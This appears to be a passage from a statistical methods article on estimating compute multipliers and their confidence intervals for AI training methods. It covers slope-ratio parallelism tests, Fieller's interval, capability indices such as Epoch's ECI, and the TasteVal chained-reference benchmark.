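*Evaluation of a standardised Vi poly-l-lysine ELISA for serology* (Rigsby, Beamish and colleagues, 2020) compared a blood test for typhoid antibodies across ten laboratories. Each laboratory diluted several serum samples and a standard serum in steps, and measured the response at each dilution. The statisticians fitted S-shaped curves and accepted a sample's curve as parallel to the standard's if the ratio of their slopes was between 0.80 and 1.25. Otherwise they did not report a potency for that sample.

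Of 474 possible results, 53 were invalid, 36 of them because of the slope ratio. One serum accounted for 21 of those 36, across four laboratories, although another serum of similarly low potency had no such problem. The slope-ratio failures therefore reflected something unusual about one sample as well as ordinary noise.

Jia, Harikumar and colleagues (2021) compared the upper limit and the distance between the limits, as well as the slope, for a reference standard for the cancer drug bevacizumab (*The First WHO International Standard for Harmonizing the Biological Activity of Bevacizumab*). They fitted curves with shared values and calculated a potency only when all three were equivalent. A single compute multiplier requires the same conditions, as the algebra above shows.

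### Whether the same rule suits benchmarks

The case for a strict rule is that readers will apply a single multiplier to models much larger or smaller than the ones used to estimate it, and they will be misled if the true value changes with the score. A strict rule also stops analysts from choosing the score at which their method looks best.

But the reason for the rule in drug testing doesn't apply to training methods. If a sample contains the same active substance as the standard, diluting it can only shift the curve sideways, so a different slope suggests that the two aren't comparable or that the test went wrong. A new training method isn't a diluted version of the old one, so it may help large models more than small ones, in which case the difference in slope is part of the result.

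The exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured have a ratio of 0.72 between LSTM and transformer, and 0.96 between older and newer transformers. Limits of 0.80 and 1.25 on this ratio would exclude the first comparison and keep the second, so the largest gain in the study would go unreported while the small, constant gains would remain.

The limits are also too loose for some benchmark comparisons. On the example curve, a slope ratio of 1.25 means slope parameters of 2 and 2.5, so the shift changes by 0.1 decades per unit of the logit. The logit rises by 4.4 units between 10% and 90% of the way from floor to ceiling, so the multiplier changes by a factor of 2.8 over that range. A method could pass with a multiplier of 2 for weak models and 5.5 for strong ones. Rigsby and colleagues intended the limits only for their own study.

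Noise also makes it hard to show that curves are parallel. Mertens and colleagues tested whether the slope on MMLU-Pro had changed over time and found no statistically significant difference. They estimated slopes of 0.642 for the first period and 0.802 for the last, a ratio of 1.25. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.22 to 0.54, which corresponds to ratios from about 0.7 to 1.8 even if the first slope is exact. The data are compatible with both parallel curves and very different ones. The whole interval has to lie within the limits to show that curves are parallel, and small ladders will often be too noisy for that.

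For benchmarks, it makes more sense to keep the test but change what happens when a method fails it. The analyst can also test the multiplier directly, instead of the slope ratio:

1. Fit both methods with the same floor and ceiling but separate slopes, using only scores in the usable range.
2. Calculate the multiplier at the lowest and highest scores that both ladders cover.
3. If the two multipliers differ by less than a factor fixed in advance, such as 1.5, and the interval for that factor stays below the limit too, refit with a shared slope and report one multiplier.
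4. If they clearly differ by more, report the multiplier at several scores, with the compute at each.
5. If the interval is too wide to decide, report the multiplier at the score where the data are best, and state that it may not hold elsewhere.

Suppose the ladders overlap between 40% and 85%, the midpoints are 0.5 decades apart and the slope parameters are 2.0 and 2.2. The multiplier rises from 2.7 to 3.7 over this range, a factor of 1.3, so one value of about 3.2 is a fair summary if the interval is narrow enough. With slope parameters of 2 and 3, the multiplier rises from 1.9 to 5.4, so the analyst should report both values.

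Drug laboratories also check their measurements with a disguised duplicate of the standard. Rigsby and colleagues rejected a whole plate of results if the duplicate's measured potency was too far from the known value. An analyst can run a similar check by leaving one old-method model out of the ladder and treating it as new. Its multiplier should be 1, and a clear departure from 1 means that the curve or the compute estimates are wrong.

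Often the new method has only one published model, so nobody can check the slope of its score curve. The method's multiplier is still well defined, but only at that model's score and compute.

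## Putting a confidence interval on the multiplier

An error in the slope of the reference curve can distort the multiplier more than an error in the score. If the slope might be close to zero, the multiplier might be almost any size.

### The log multiplier as a ratio

If the new model's vertical gain is g and the local slope of the reference curve is b per decade, the old method needs about g/b more decades to catch up:

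log10(multiplier) ≈ g / b

The relation is exact for a logistic curve if both g and b are in logits, as in Mertens and colleagues' equation. With raw scores, it holds only where the curve is nearly straight.

Both the gain g and the slope b are estimates. Suppose g is 0.06 (6 points) with a standard error of 0.015, b is 0.08 per decade with a standard error of 0.03, and the errors are independent. The shift is then 0.06/0.08 = 0.75 decades, a multiplier of 5.6.

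The usual approximation is the delta method, which for a ratio combines the two relative errors:

SE of the shift = (g/b) × √((SE_g/g)² + (SE_b/b)²) = 0.75 × √(0.25² + 0.375²) = 0.34 decades

The 95% interval is 0.75 ± 0.66 decades, or a multiplier between 1.2 and 26. This interval is symmetric on the log scale, but an error in the slope changes the multiplier more if the true slope is lower than the estimate than if it is higher. If the true slope is one standard error higher, at 0.11, the multiplier is 3.5. If it is one standard error lower, at 0.05, the multiplier is 16, and if it is two standard errors lower, the multiplier is 1,000.

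### Fieller's interval

The statistician E. C. Fieller solved this problem in papers published between 1932 and 1954, and laboratories routinely use his method for relative potency. It avoids division. If the true shift is θ, then g − θb has an expected value of zero. The method tests every possible θ and keeps those for which g − θb is within 1.96 standard errors of zero:

(g − θb)² ≤ 1.96² × (SE_g² − 2θ × cov + θ² × SE_b²)

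Here cov is the covariance between the errors of the gain and the slope, which is zero if they are independent. The two ends of the interval are then the solutions of a quadratic equation:

θ = (gb ± √(g²b² − A × C)) / A, with A = b² − 1.96² × SE_b² and C = g² − 1.96² × SE_g²

In the example, A is 0.00294, C is 0.00274 and gb is 0.0048. The ends of the confidence interval are 0.315 and 2.947 decades, so the interval for the multiplier is 2.1 to about 885.

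The interval is finite only if A is positive, that is, if the slope is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The next table varies only the slope's standard error, with the gain fixed at 0.06 ± 0.015 and the slope at 0.08.

| Standard error of the slope | Slope divided by its error | Usual approximation | Fieller's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (slope known exactly) | – | 2.4 to 13 | 2.4 to 13 |
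| 0.008 | 10 | 2.3 to 14 | 2.4 to 15 |
| 0.020 | 4 | 1.7 to 19 | 2.2 to 43 |
| 0.030 | 2.7 | 1.2 to 26 | 2.1 to 885 |
| 0.045 | 1.8 | 0.7 to 45 | 1.9 upwards, no limit |

Von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, explain the method with a drawing. The slope b is on the horizontal axis and the gain g is on the vertical axis, so the line from the origin to the estimate has a steepness of g/b. An ellipse around the estimate represents the errors. Two lines from the origin just touch the ellipse, and their steepnesses are the ends of Fieller's interval. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, where b is zero, the interval has no upper end. If it contains the origin, the data are compatible with every ratio.

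All but the last row of the table belong to the first, finite case. In the last row, the ellipse crosses the vertical axis, and the set consists of multipliers above 1.9 and multipliers below about 0.00000006. The lower part comes from negative slopes, which would mean that the old method gets worse with more compute. An analyst who rules that out can drop the lower part and report "at least 1.9". If the gain had been 0.01 instead of 0.06, the set would have included every multiplier.

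Three details can change the interval a lot:

- **The number of ladder models.** The factor 1.96 assumes that the standard errors are well known. If the slope's error comes from the scatter of five models around a line, the right factor is 3.18, from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. A slope of 0.08 ± 0.03 is only 2.7 standard errors from zero, so the finite interval of 2.1 to 885 would become open-ended. With four models, the factor is 4.30.
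- **The width of the ladder.** Spreading the same number of models over twice as many decades halves the slope's error, if the curve stays straight. An error of 0.015 instead of 0.03 would narrow the interval to between 2.3 and 24.
- **The new model's position.** The gain depends on the fitted line, so its error is usually related to the slope's. For a straight-line fit, cov = −(x − x̄) × SE_b², where x is the new model's log compute and x̄ the ladder's average. With the same standard errors, a new model a quarter of a decade above the average has an interval of 1.8 to 3,900. For one a quarter of a decade below it, the interval is 2.6 to 184.

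### Why a better formula cannot remove the problem

Gleser and Hwang (1987) proved in *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter in Errors-in-Variables and Related Models* that intervals with no upper end are unavoidable, rather than a defect of Fieller's method. Their theorem covers several problems, including inverse regression, where one fits a line and then uses it to estimate the input that produced an outcome. Estimating compute from a benchmark score is a problem of this kind. For such problems, no confidence interval has both a positive guaranteed confidence and a finite expected length.

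Suppose, for example, that the true slope is 0.001 per decade and the true gain is 0.006. The shift is six decades, a multiplier of a million. But with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.015, the data look almost exactly as they would if the slope and the gain were both zero. The same is true of a slope of 0.001 with a gain of 0.012, or of any other pair of values this small, whatever their ratio. A method whose intervals include the true multiplier 95% of the time must therefore produce an interval that includes nearly every multiplier when applied to such data.

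Dufour (1997), in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics With Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models*, extended the result and applied it to the ratio of two regression coefficients. In the worst case, any interval of the form "estimate plus or minus some standard errors" has zero coverage, whatever its stated confidence level. The interval may contain the true value 95% of the time when the slope is steep, but its coverage can be arbitrarily close to zero when the slope is close enough to zero. Dufour also found that bootstrapping does not help if it produces only finite intervals. Sets based on the likelihood ratio can be valid because they can become unbounded, and for a ratio of regression coefficients this set is a general form of Fieller's.

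How much this matters depends on the slope's relative error. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, simulated the competing methods with samples of 20 and 500 pairs of measurements. Fieller's sets contained the true ratio close to 95% of the time throughout. The delta method was also accurate when the denominator was clearly different from zero, and Franz recommends it only if the denominator's standard error is less than a third of its value. When the standard error is larger, methods other than Fieller's can be far off. In one published experiment that Franz recalculated, the denominator was barely distinguishable from zero, and Fieller's upper limit for the ratio was 498, while every other method he tried put it below 10.

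Franz's threshold is too lenient for compute multipliers. In the third row of the table, the slope's error is only a quarter of its value, yet the usual approximation gives an upper limit of 19 and Fieller's method gives 43. An interval can contain the true shift about 95% of the time and still have most of its misses on the high side. Converting the shift from decades to a multiplier magnifies those misses. Fieller's formula needs no extra data, so there is little reason to use the approximation.

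Publishing only the multipliers with finite intervals is also a mistake. Franz points out that the coverage of intervals selected this way can be arbitrarily low.

### Assuming a minimum slope

To avoid this problem, the analyst has to assume that the slope is at least some definite positive value. Assuming only that it is positive is not enough, because Dufour's result holds even when zero is excluded, and slopes just above zero cause the same problem.

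A simple method from von Luxburg and Franz then gives a finite interval. Calculate a 97.5% interval for the gain and another for the slope, and divide one by the other. Since each misses with a probability of 2.5%, the result contains the true ratio at least 95% of the time. In the case with a slope error of 0.045, the steps are:

1. The gain is 0.06 ± 2.24 × 0.015, or 0.026 to 0.094.
2. The slope is 0.08 ± 2.24 × 0.045, or −0.021 to 0.181. Assuming a minimum of 0.04 leaves 0.04 to 0.181.
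3. The smallest shift is 0.026/0.181 = 0.15 decades and the largest is 0.094/0.04 = 2.34, so the multiplier is between 1.4 and about 220.

The upper limit now depends almost entirely on the assumed minimum slope. It would be 36 with a minimum slope of 0.06 and about 48,000 with 0.02. The lower limit does not depend on this assumption.

An analyst can defend a minimum slope with evidence from other model ladders that cover the same scores on the same benchmark. The shape of the benchmark's curve can also help. If it has the same floor and ceiling as the example curve and is at least half as steep, the slope is at least 0.0675 for scores between 10% and 90% of the way from floor to ceiling. The analyst should set the minimum slope before calculating the new model's multiplier.

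Assuming a minimum slope is not justified close to the floor or the ceiling, because the true slope approaches zero there. The interval should be left unbounded in those regions. Capping the multiplier itself, at 1,000 for example, does not solve the problem either, because in the hardest cases a valid interval would have to extend to the cap.

### The yearly rate from three model families

The same ratio is behind a well-known estimate of progress in training methods. Ho and colleagues place models on one capability scale, built from many benchmarks, and describe capability as

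capability = k × ln(training compute) + b.

The slope k measures how much capability improves with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the training method. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The paper's central figures are 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, so the yearly factor is exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The slope comes from three families of models by Meta. Each family has four models trained with the same recipe.

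| Family | k | Δb per year (95% interval) | Yearly rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 5 (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 4 (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 20 (7 to 50) |

Ho and colleagues give an overall range of 1 to 50, from the lowest limit in the last column to the highest. They calculated the intervals from the error in the trend of b over time. For LLaMA 2, exp(0.05/0.20) is 1.3 and exp(0.47/0.20) is 10.5, which match the published limits after rounding. Each interval therefore treats its family's k as exact, although k is the slope of a line through four points. By Fieller's condition, with four points, the rate has an upper limit only if k is at least 4.3 standard errors from zero.

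The overall range allows for some of this error, because it covers three different slopes. If the three values of k were a random sample of possible slopes, their mean would have a standard error of 0.024 and, with two degrees of freedom, a 95% interval of 0.065 to 0.27. With Δb held at 0.297, this uncertainty in the slope alone would put the yearly rate anywhere from 3 to 100. Three families from one company are hardly a random sample, so these limits are rough, but they show that 1 to 50 is not a 95% interval.

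The errors in Δb and k are also related. When k is lower, compute explains less of the growth in capability, so more of that growth is attributed to better methods and Δb rises. If Δb were fixed at 0.297, k values of 0.20 and 0.12 would give yearly rates of 4.4 and 12, but the published rates, which use a Δb recalculated for each k, are 4 and 20.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that k is the main source of uncertainty. They are suspicious of the low value for LLaMA 3.1 but found no good reason to exclude it. They also tried other ways to estimate the slope. Fitting one line to all models with known compute gives a k of 0.22, with a 95% interval of only 0.19 to 0.24. The yearly rate among the models with the highest b at each date is then 3.5 (95% interval 2.6 to 4.8). A regression on compute and release date together gives a yearly rate of 20 (7 to 40), and the intervals for the two rates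 do not overlap.

Neither alternative is clearly better than using the families. The line through all models gives a narrow interval, but its slope is biased because newer models have better methods as well as more compute, which makes k too high and the rate too low. The regression is meant to separate the two influences, but compute and release date rise together, so the data show little about which caused the gains.

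Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, included the slope's error in a similar estimate. They used time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Their slope is the elasticity, the percentage by which the horizon grows when compute grows by 1%:

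yearly growth in ln(efficiency) = yearly growth in ln(horizon) / elasticity − yearly growth in ln(compute)

Resampling the METR data 10,000 times, with a new elasticity drawn from a normal distribution each time, gave an estimate of 1.265 with a 95% interval of 0.667 to 3.614. This is a yearly rate of 3.5 (1.9 to 37). The upper limit of the rate is more than ten times the estimate, while the lower limit is a little more than half of it, as one would expect from dividing by an uncertain slope.

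### Comparing the bootstrap, profile likelihood and Bayesian intervals

Fieller's formula assumes a straight line and normal errors. Other methods can handle a full S-shaped curve and a small number of correct answers, but they behave very differently when the slope is uncertain.

The bootstrap resamples the data many times with replacement and recalculates the multiplier each time. The simplest version, the percentile bootstrap, takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Profile likelihood fixes the multiplier at each possible value, refits all the other parameters, and keeps the values whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. With normal errors of known size, it gives the same set as Fieller's method. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution for the unknown quantities and updates it with the data.

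The table applies them to the invented case. The bootstrap row comes from drawing gains and slopes from normal distributions, and the Bayesian row uses a prior of 0.10 ± 0.02 for the slope.

| Method | Slope 0.08 ± 0.03 | Slope 0.08 ± 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 2.0 to 520 | 0.0015 to 300,000 |
| Profile likelihood | 2.1 to 885 | 1.9 upwards, no limit |
| Bayesian | 2.0 to 14 | 2.0 to 14 |

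The bootstrap does reasonably well in the first column. In the second, nearly 4% of the drawn slopes are negative, which turns some large multipliers into tiny ones and makes the lower limit meaningless. Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2019), in *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations*, prove that the percentile bootstrap can still work when the denominator shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. For samples of a fixed size, however, they find that intervals with guaranteed coverage exist only at some confidence levels.

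Franz recommends a variant by Hwang that bootstraps (g − θb) divided by its standard error, then solves Fieller's quadratic equation. This variant can produce an unbounded confidence set and suits skewed data better than Fieller's method. But in Franz's simulations with fewer than 15 observations, the intervals from all the bootstrap methods contained the true value slightly less often than they should have, and many model ladders are shorter than that.

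The Bayesian interval is the same in both columns because most of the information about the slope comes from the prior (84% in the second column). Relying on the prior this heavily is a softer version of assuming a minimum slope, and it needs the same justification. A prior based on ten similar ladders may be better evidence about the slope than the ladder at hand, but one chosen for convenience only obscures how weakly the data constrain the slope.

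Near the floor, the methods differ even if the reference curve is known exactly. On the example curve, the multiplier has no lower limit for a model that scores 28% on 500 four-option questions.

- The usual approximation gives a factor of 4.8 in each direction, so it invents a lower limit.
- About 7% of bootstrap samples score at or below chance, where the curve has no corresponding compute. If the software drops them, the lower limit is about a tenth of the estimate. If the analyst counts them as multipliers of zero, the interval correctly has no lower limit. On a free-answer test where the model solved nothing, every bootstrap sample would also be zero, and the bootstrap would show no uncertainty at all.
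- With profile likelihood, the log-likelihood of pure guessing is only 1.17 below the maximum. That is less than 1.92, so the interval stays open. With about 820 questions or more, the same score would have a lower limit.
- A Bayesian lower limit depends on where the prior ends. If all log multipliers are equally likely down to a thousandth of the estimate, the limit is about 1/700 of the estimate. If the prior extends to a millionth, the limit is about 1/600,000. The upper limit hardly changes, at 2.2 and 1.9 times the estimate.

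Profile likelihood is the best default for benchmark scores because it can use the binomial distribution of correct answers, follows the curve's real shape, and leaves the interval open-ended when the data don't limit it. The coverage of its 95% interval is approximate, particularly with few models or when a parameter is at the edge of its permitted range. A Bayesian interval is a useful addition if the analyst shows the result under at least two priors.

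### Computing and reporting an interval

1. Write down the gain, the slope, their standard errors and their covariance. The gain's error should include every source of noise that matters for the claim, including training noise. If several pairs of models measure the same multiplier, average the gains and the slopes first and divide afterwards. Averaging the separate ratios gives too much influence to pairs whose slope happens to be near zero.
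2. Divide the slope by its standard error. If the result is below 1.96, or below the larger factor for a short ladder, the interval is open-ended.
3. Solve Fieller's equation and convert the ends from decades to multipliers. If the gain covers a curved part of the reference curve, or a score is close to the floor or ceiling, use profile likelihood with the full curve instead.
4. If the interval is open-ended, keep the limit that the data do provide. Add a finite interval only if there is a defensible minimum slope or prior, and report it separately.
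5. To convert to a yearly rate, divide both ends in decades by the number of years. An open end stays open.
6. Publish the gain and slope with their errors, so that readers can repeat the calculation with other assumptions.

When the slope error is 0.045, a complete report could read: "The estimated multiplier is 5.6. The 95% confidence set starts at 1.9 and has no upper limit, because the slope of the reference curve (0.08 ± 0.045 per decade) is not clearly above zero. If the slope is at least 0.04, as in earlier model ladders on this benchmark, the multiplier is between 1.4 and 220."

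Readers can check a published interval in a similar way, by dividing the limits of the gain by a fixed slope. If this reproduces the interval, as it does for the LLaMA families, the calculation left out the slope's error and the interval should be wider. When the paper also gives the slope's standard error, readers can use Fieller's formula to calculate how much wider.

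## Measuring gains that exceed one benchmark's range

No single benchmark can measure both the oldest and the newest models across several years of progress. Analysts can instead fit results from many benchmarks together to place every model on one capability scale. They can also compare each model with a reference model of similar strength and multiply the resulting ratios.

### One capability scale for many benchmarks

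Ho and colleagues built such a scale for their Rosetta Stone paper. They describe the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = logistic(α_b × (C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the model's capability, a single number that applies to every benchmark. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50%. The slope α_b sets how quickly the score rises with capability. Training compute doesn't appear in the formula.

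Only differences on this scale are meaningful. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. Epoch AI publishes an updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

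The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of all possible pairs. Each model had scores on at least four benchmarks, and this overlap connects easy tests to hard ones. For example, Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini at 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a mathematics competition test, and at 19% on the much harder FrontierMath. If both benchmarks had a slope of 0.1 per ECI point, the link would work like this:

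1. On OTIS Mock AIME, GPT-5 mini is logit(0.78)/0.1 = 12.7 points above the difficulty.
2. On FrontierMath, it is logit(0.19)/0.1 = −14.5 points from the difficulty, so FrontierMath is 27.2 points harder.
3. A weaker model that scores 40% on OTIS Mock AIME is 4.1 points below that test's difficulty. A stronger model that scores 60% on FrontierMath is 4.1 points above that one's.
4. The two models are 27.2 + 4.1 + 4.1 = 35 points apart, although they have taken no test in common.

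If GPT-5 mini is unusually good at competition problems, the 27.2 points is too high. The full fit reduces this risk by using every model with scores on both tests.

Converting a capability difference into a compute multiplier requires dividing it by a slope, the capability gained per unit of ln compute. On the original scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and GPT-4.5 has 2.09. With Ho and colleagues' central slope of 0.168, GPT-4.5's recipe would need exp(0.56/0.168) = 28 times as much compute to close the gap. Their slopes for individual model families range from 0.20 to 0.12, which gives multipliers from 16 to 106. The scale can compare models that no single benchmark could, but uncertainty about the slope still affects the multiplier, as it does the yearly rate derived from the same scale.

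The formula also has a floor of 0%. A model that only guesses on a four-option test would score 25%, so if an analyst applied the formula to raw scores, the model would appear to be just 1.1/α below the test's difficulty. Scores therefore need rescaling for chance before the fit.

### Why new benchmarks look too hard

Linking works best when some models score in the middle of the range on both tests. The newest benchmarks often lack such models, so Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

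Low scores alone don't determine both a benchmark's difficulty and its slope. Suppose every model tested so far has a capability near 150 ECI points and scores about 2% on a new benchmark. Since logit(0.02) is −3.9, the difficulty is 150 + 3.9/α, where α is the slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives slopes of 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The new benchmark's difficulty would be 169 with the first slope and 199 with the second.

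Overestimating a new benchmark's difficulty can also inflate multipliers. If the analyst keeps the old difficulty estimate and uses no other scores, the first model to score 50% on the benchmark would get a capability estimate equal to that difficulty, which is too high. Refitting the scale with the new result reduces the error but also changes the estimates for other models.

### What one capability number hides

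A new method could have a multiplier of 10 in mathematics and 1 in history. If a scale combined one benchmark from each subject, with equal slopes and scores near the middle, the fitted shift would be half a decade of compute, the average of one decade and zero. This gives a multiplier of 3.2, which is wrong for both subjects.

The result also depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the scale contains. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves nearly doubles its weight, although the questions stay the same. Splitting the mathematics test this way would raise the multiplier from 3.2 to 4.6.

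Real models have different strengths. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than the fit predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, a test of identifying where photographs were taken. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. The fit's mean squared error was 0.0098, so a typical prediction was about 10 percentage points off. Item noise on a test of 198 questions is at most 3.6 points, so much of the error on tests of that size must have other causes, such as specialisation, different test setups or the wrong curve shape.

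Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones. This supports using a single scale to rank models, but it is much weaker evidence about multipliers. Two benchmarks can rank every model identically while one gives a new method a multiplier of 10 and the other a multiplier of 3.

The overall trend also depends little on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues refitted the scale 100 times, leaving out some benchmarks at random each time, and capability grew by between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the fits. This stability supports a claim about general progress, but it can't show whether a particular method helped one skill more than another.

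### The current Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and Epoch AI has replaced the least-squares fit of the original paper with a Bayesian one. It estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and gives each model a 90% credible interval. The fit assumes that a score with expected value μ varies with a standard deviation of

2σ_b × √(μ(1 − μ)).

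Here σ_b is the noise at a score of 50%. The fit estimates it separately for each benchmark, so noisy benchmarks have less influence. The noise shrinks towards both ends of the scale, as binomial noise does.

Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's scores are between 10% and 90% after normalisation. It keeps all of that model's scores, including those near 0% and 100%. Dropping extreme scores individually would favour lucky ones. The fit replaces scores of exactly 0% and 100% with 0.1% and 99.9%, but having at least four scores in the middle range limits how much this can matter.

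Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o1-mini at 136.6 ECI points (133.0 to 138.0) and o1 at 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7). A tenfold increase in compute corresponds to 0.168 × ln 10 = 0.39 units on the original scale, or very roughly 10 ECI points. The o1-mini interval therefore spans a factor of about 3 in equivalent compute, and the o1 interval a factor of about 2. Neither factor includes the uncertainty in how many points correspond to a tenfold increase.

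The intervals describe each model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose scores have no uncertainty by definition. Epoch AI notes that a model's value may shift slightly when new results arrive for other models, so the two ECI values used to calculate a multiplier should come from the same edition.

Scales fitted to different collections of scores are harder to compare. The web notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe Anthropic's internal version of the index, which has about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. The notes advise against comparing its values directly with the public ones because few results link the two sets of benchmarks.

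### Separate indices for mathematics and programming

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* offers separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity to show how a model's strengths differ. For mathematics and software engineering, Epoch AI keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates capability from that domain's benchmarks. A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

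These indices can't show whether the whole field has improved faster in mathematics than in programming. Suppose every model's mathematical ability grew twice as fast as its general capability. The general fit would give mathematics benchmarks steeper slopes, and the Math ECI, which uses those slopes, would still rise at the general pace. Epoch AI therefore warns against using the indices to compare long-term progress between domains. The indices can show when one family of models has moved ahead of other models in mathematics, but a compute multiplier for mathematics would still need a reference curve based on mathematics scores and training compute.

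### Item-level and adaptive tests

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations, applies the same kind of curve to individual questions. A comment on *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the two-parameter version, in which each question has its own difficulty and slope. Splitting a benchmark in two then doesn't change the result, because each question keeps its weight. Land and Bikel recently fitted a model to about 19,000 individual questions. Ho and colleagues used average scores instead, because they wanted to cover as many kinds of task as possible and many benchmarks don't publish results for individual questions.

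Question-level curves also make adaptive testing possible. After each answer, the tester updates the estimate of the model's ability and chooses the next question to be as informative as possible. In the two-parameter model, the information from a question is

α² × p(1 − p),

where p is the model's probability of answering correctly. The standard error of the ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With a slope of 2 per decade, 100 questions that a model has a 50% chance of solving fix its equivalent compute to within a 95% factor of 1.6. If the model has only a 4% chance on each question, the factor is 3.2. Matching the first result with the harder questions would take about 650 of them.

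In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), Li and colleagues propose adaptive tests as an alternative to fixed benchmarks. When these tests are used to estimate compute multipliers, the old and new models will often answer different questions, so the analyst loses much of the noise reduction from pairing their results. Adaptive tests also can't measure a model that solves every question in the bank, and difficulty estimates are least certain for the hardest questions, for the same reason as with new benchmarks.

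### Why a single reference fails in TasteVal

Chaining expresses every comparison in compute, which avoids the need for an abstract capability scale. TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) uses this method. Its multipliers measure compute used for experiments rather than training, but weak and strong models pose the same problem.

On each of the eight tasks, the model under test only plans and interprets the experiments, while a fixed second model writes and runs the code. Each run is limited to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. At least two human experts also attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt serves as the baseline. If the experts needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

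When two runs end at different scores, Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower final score. The weaker run's compute is its whole budget, and the stronger run's compute is the time it took to reach that score. This works badly if the final scores are far apart. Suppose the experts and the model each have 40 hours, and the experts make their first submission after 2. A model that never matches that submission gets a multiplier of 2/40 = 0.05, whether it came close or produced nothing useful. A model that reaches the experts' final score after 10 hours gets 40/10 = 4, whether it stops improving there or later triples the score.

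### Linking three references

Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use three references, which are GPT-4, the human experts and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date, and assign the experts the release date of Claude Opus 4.8. To convert the results into expert units, they use bridging models that two neighbouring references can both measure:

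link ratio = (bridging model's multiplier against the older reference) / (its multiplier against the newer one).

Dividing the bridging model's multiplier against the older reference by its multiplier against the newer one cancels the model's compute and leaves the efficiency of the newer reference relative to the older. For example, if a bridging model has a multiplier of 2.4 against GPT-4 and 0.08 against the experts, the experts are 2.4/0.08 = 30 times as efficient as GPT-4. Another model with a multiplier of 1.5 against GPT-4 then has a multiplier of 1.5/30 = 0.05 against the experts.

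A bridging model's multiplier against each reference, averaged over the tasks, must fall between 0.05 and 3.0. Outside this window, the problems that affect a single reference make the ratio unreliable. The window also limits how far apart two neighbouring references can be, since no bridging model can give an average link above 3/0.05 = 60. A larger gap would need another reference in between.

The link between two references varied by up to a factor of nine across tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn estimate it separately for each task and take the geometric mean of the converted multipliers. With only eight tasks, this mean is still uncertain. If the links were spread evenly on a log scale over a ninefold range, the 95% interval for their average would extend by a factor of about 1.9 in each direction.

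### TasteVal's results and their uncertainty

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, because single-task multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude.

The interval leaves out some uncertainty about the references, because Jaffe and Sherburn resampled tasks and model runs but kept the reference curves and the set of bridging models fixed. The expert curve uses the best of about three attempts per task, while a model's multiplier is an average over six runs. A typical expert would therefore score below 1 against this baseline, and a different group of experts could have set a higher or lower baseline.

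The best multiplier doubled every 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0) after December 2025, compared with every 14.0 months (6.6 to 54) before. Final scores, on a scale where 0 is the weak baseline and 1 is the experts' result, doubled every 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8) over the whole period, and their pace did not change significantly.

| Model | Final score relative to the experts | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
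| GPT-5 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.01 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.14 | 2.30 |

Between o1 and GPT-5, the final score rose 2.4-fold and the multiplier only 1.7-fold. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the final score rose 1.6-fold and the multiplier 8-fold. A likely reason is that scores improve more slowly late in a run, so a slightly better result near the experts' level saves many hours of experiments. If so, the faster doubling is real when measured in compute, but part of it reflects the shape of the experts' curve rather than a sudden change in the models.

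Chaining doesn't seem to cause the acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared every model directly with the experts, or changed the window or other choices, the median doubling time after the break stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. Run length does matter, since doubling was slower when they counted only the first hours of each run.

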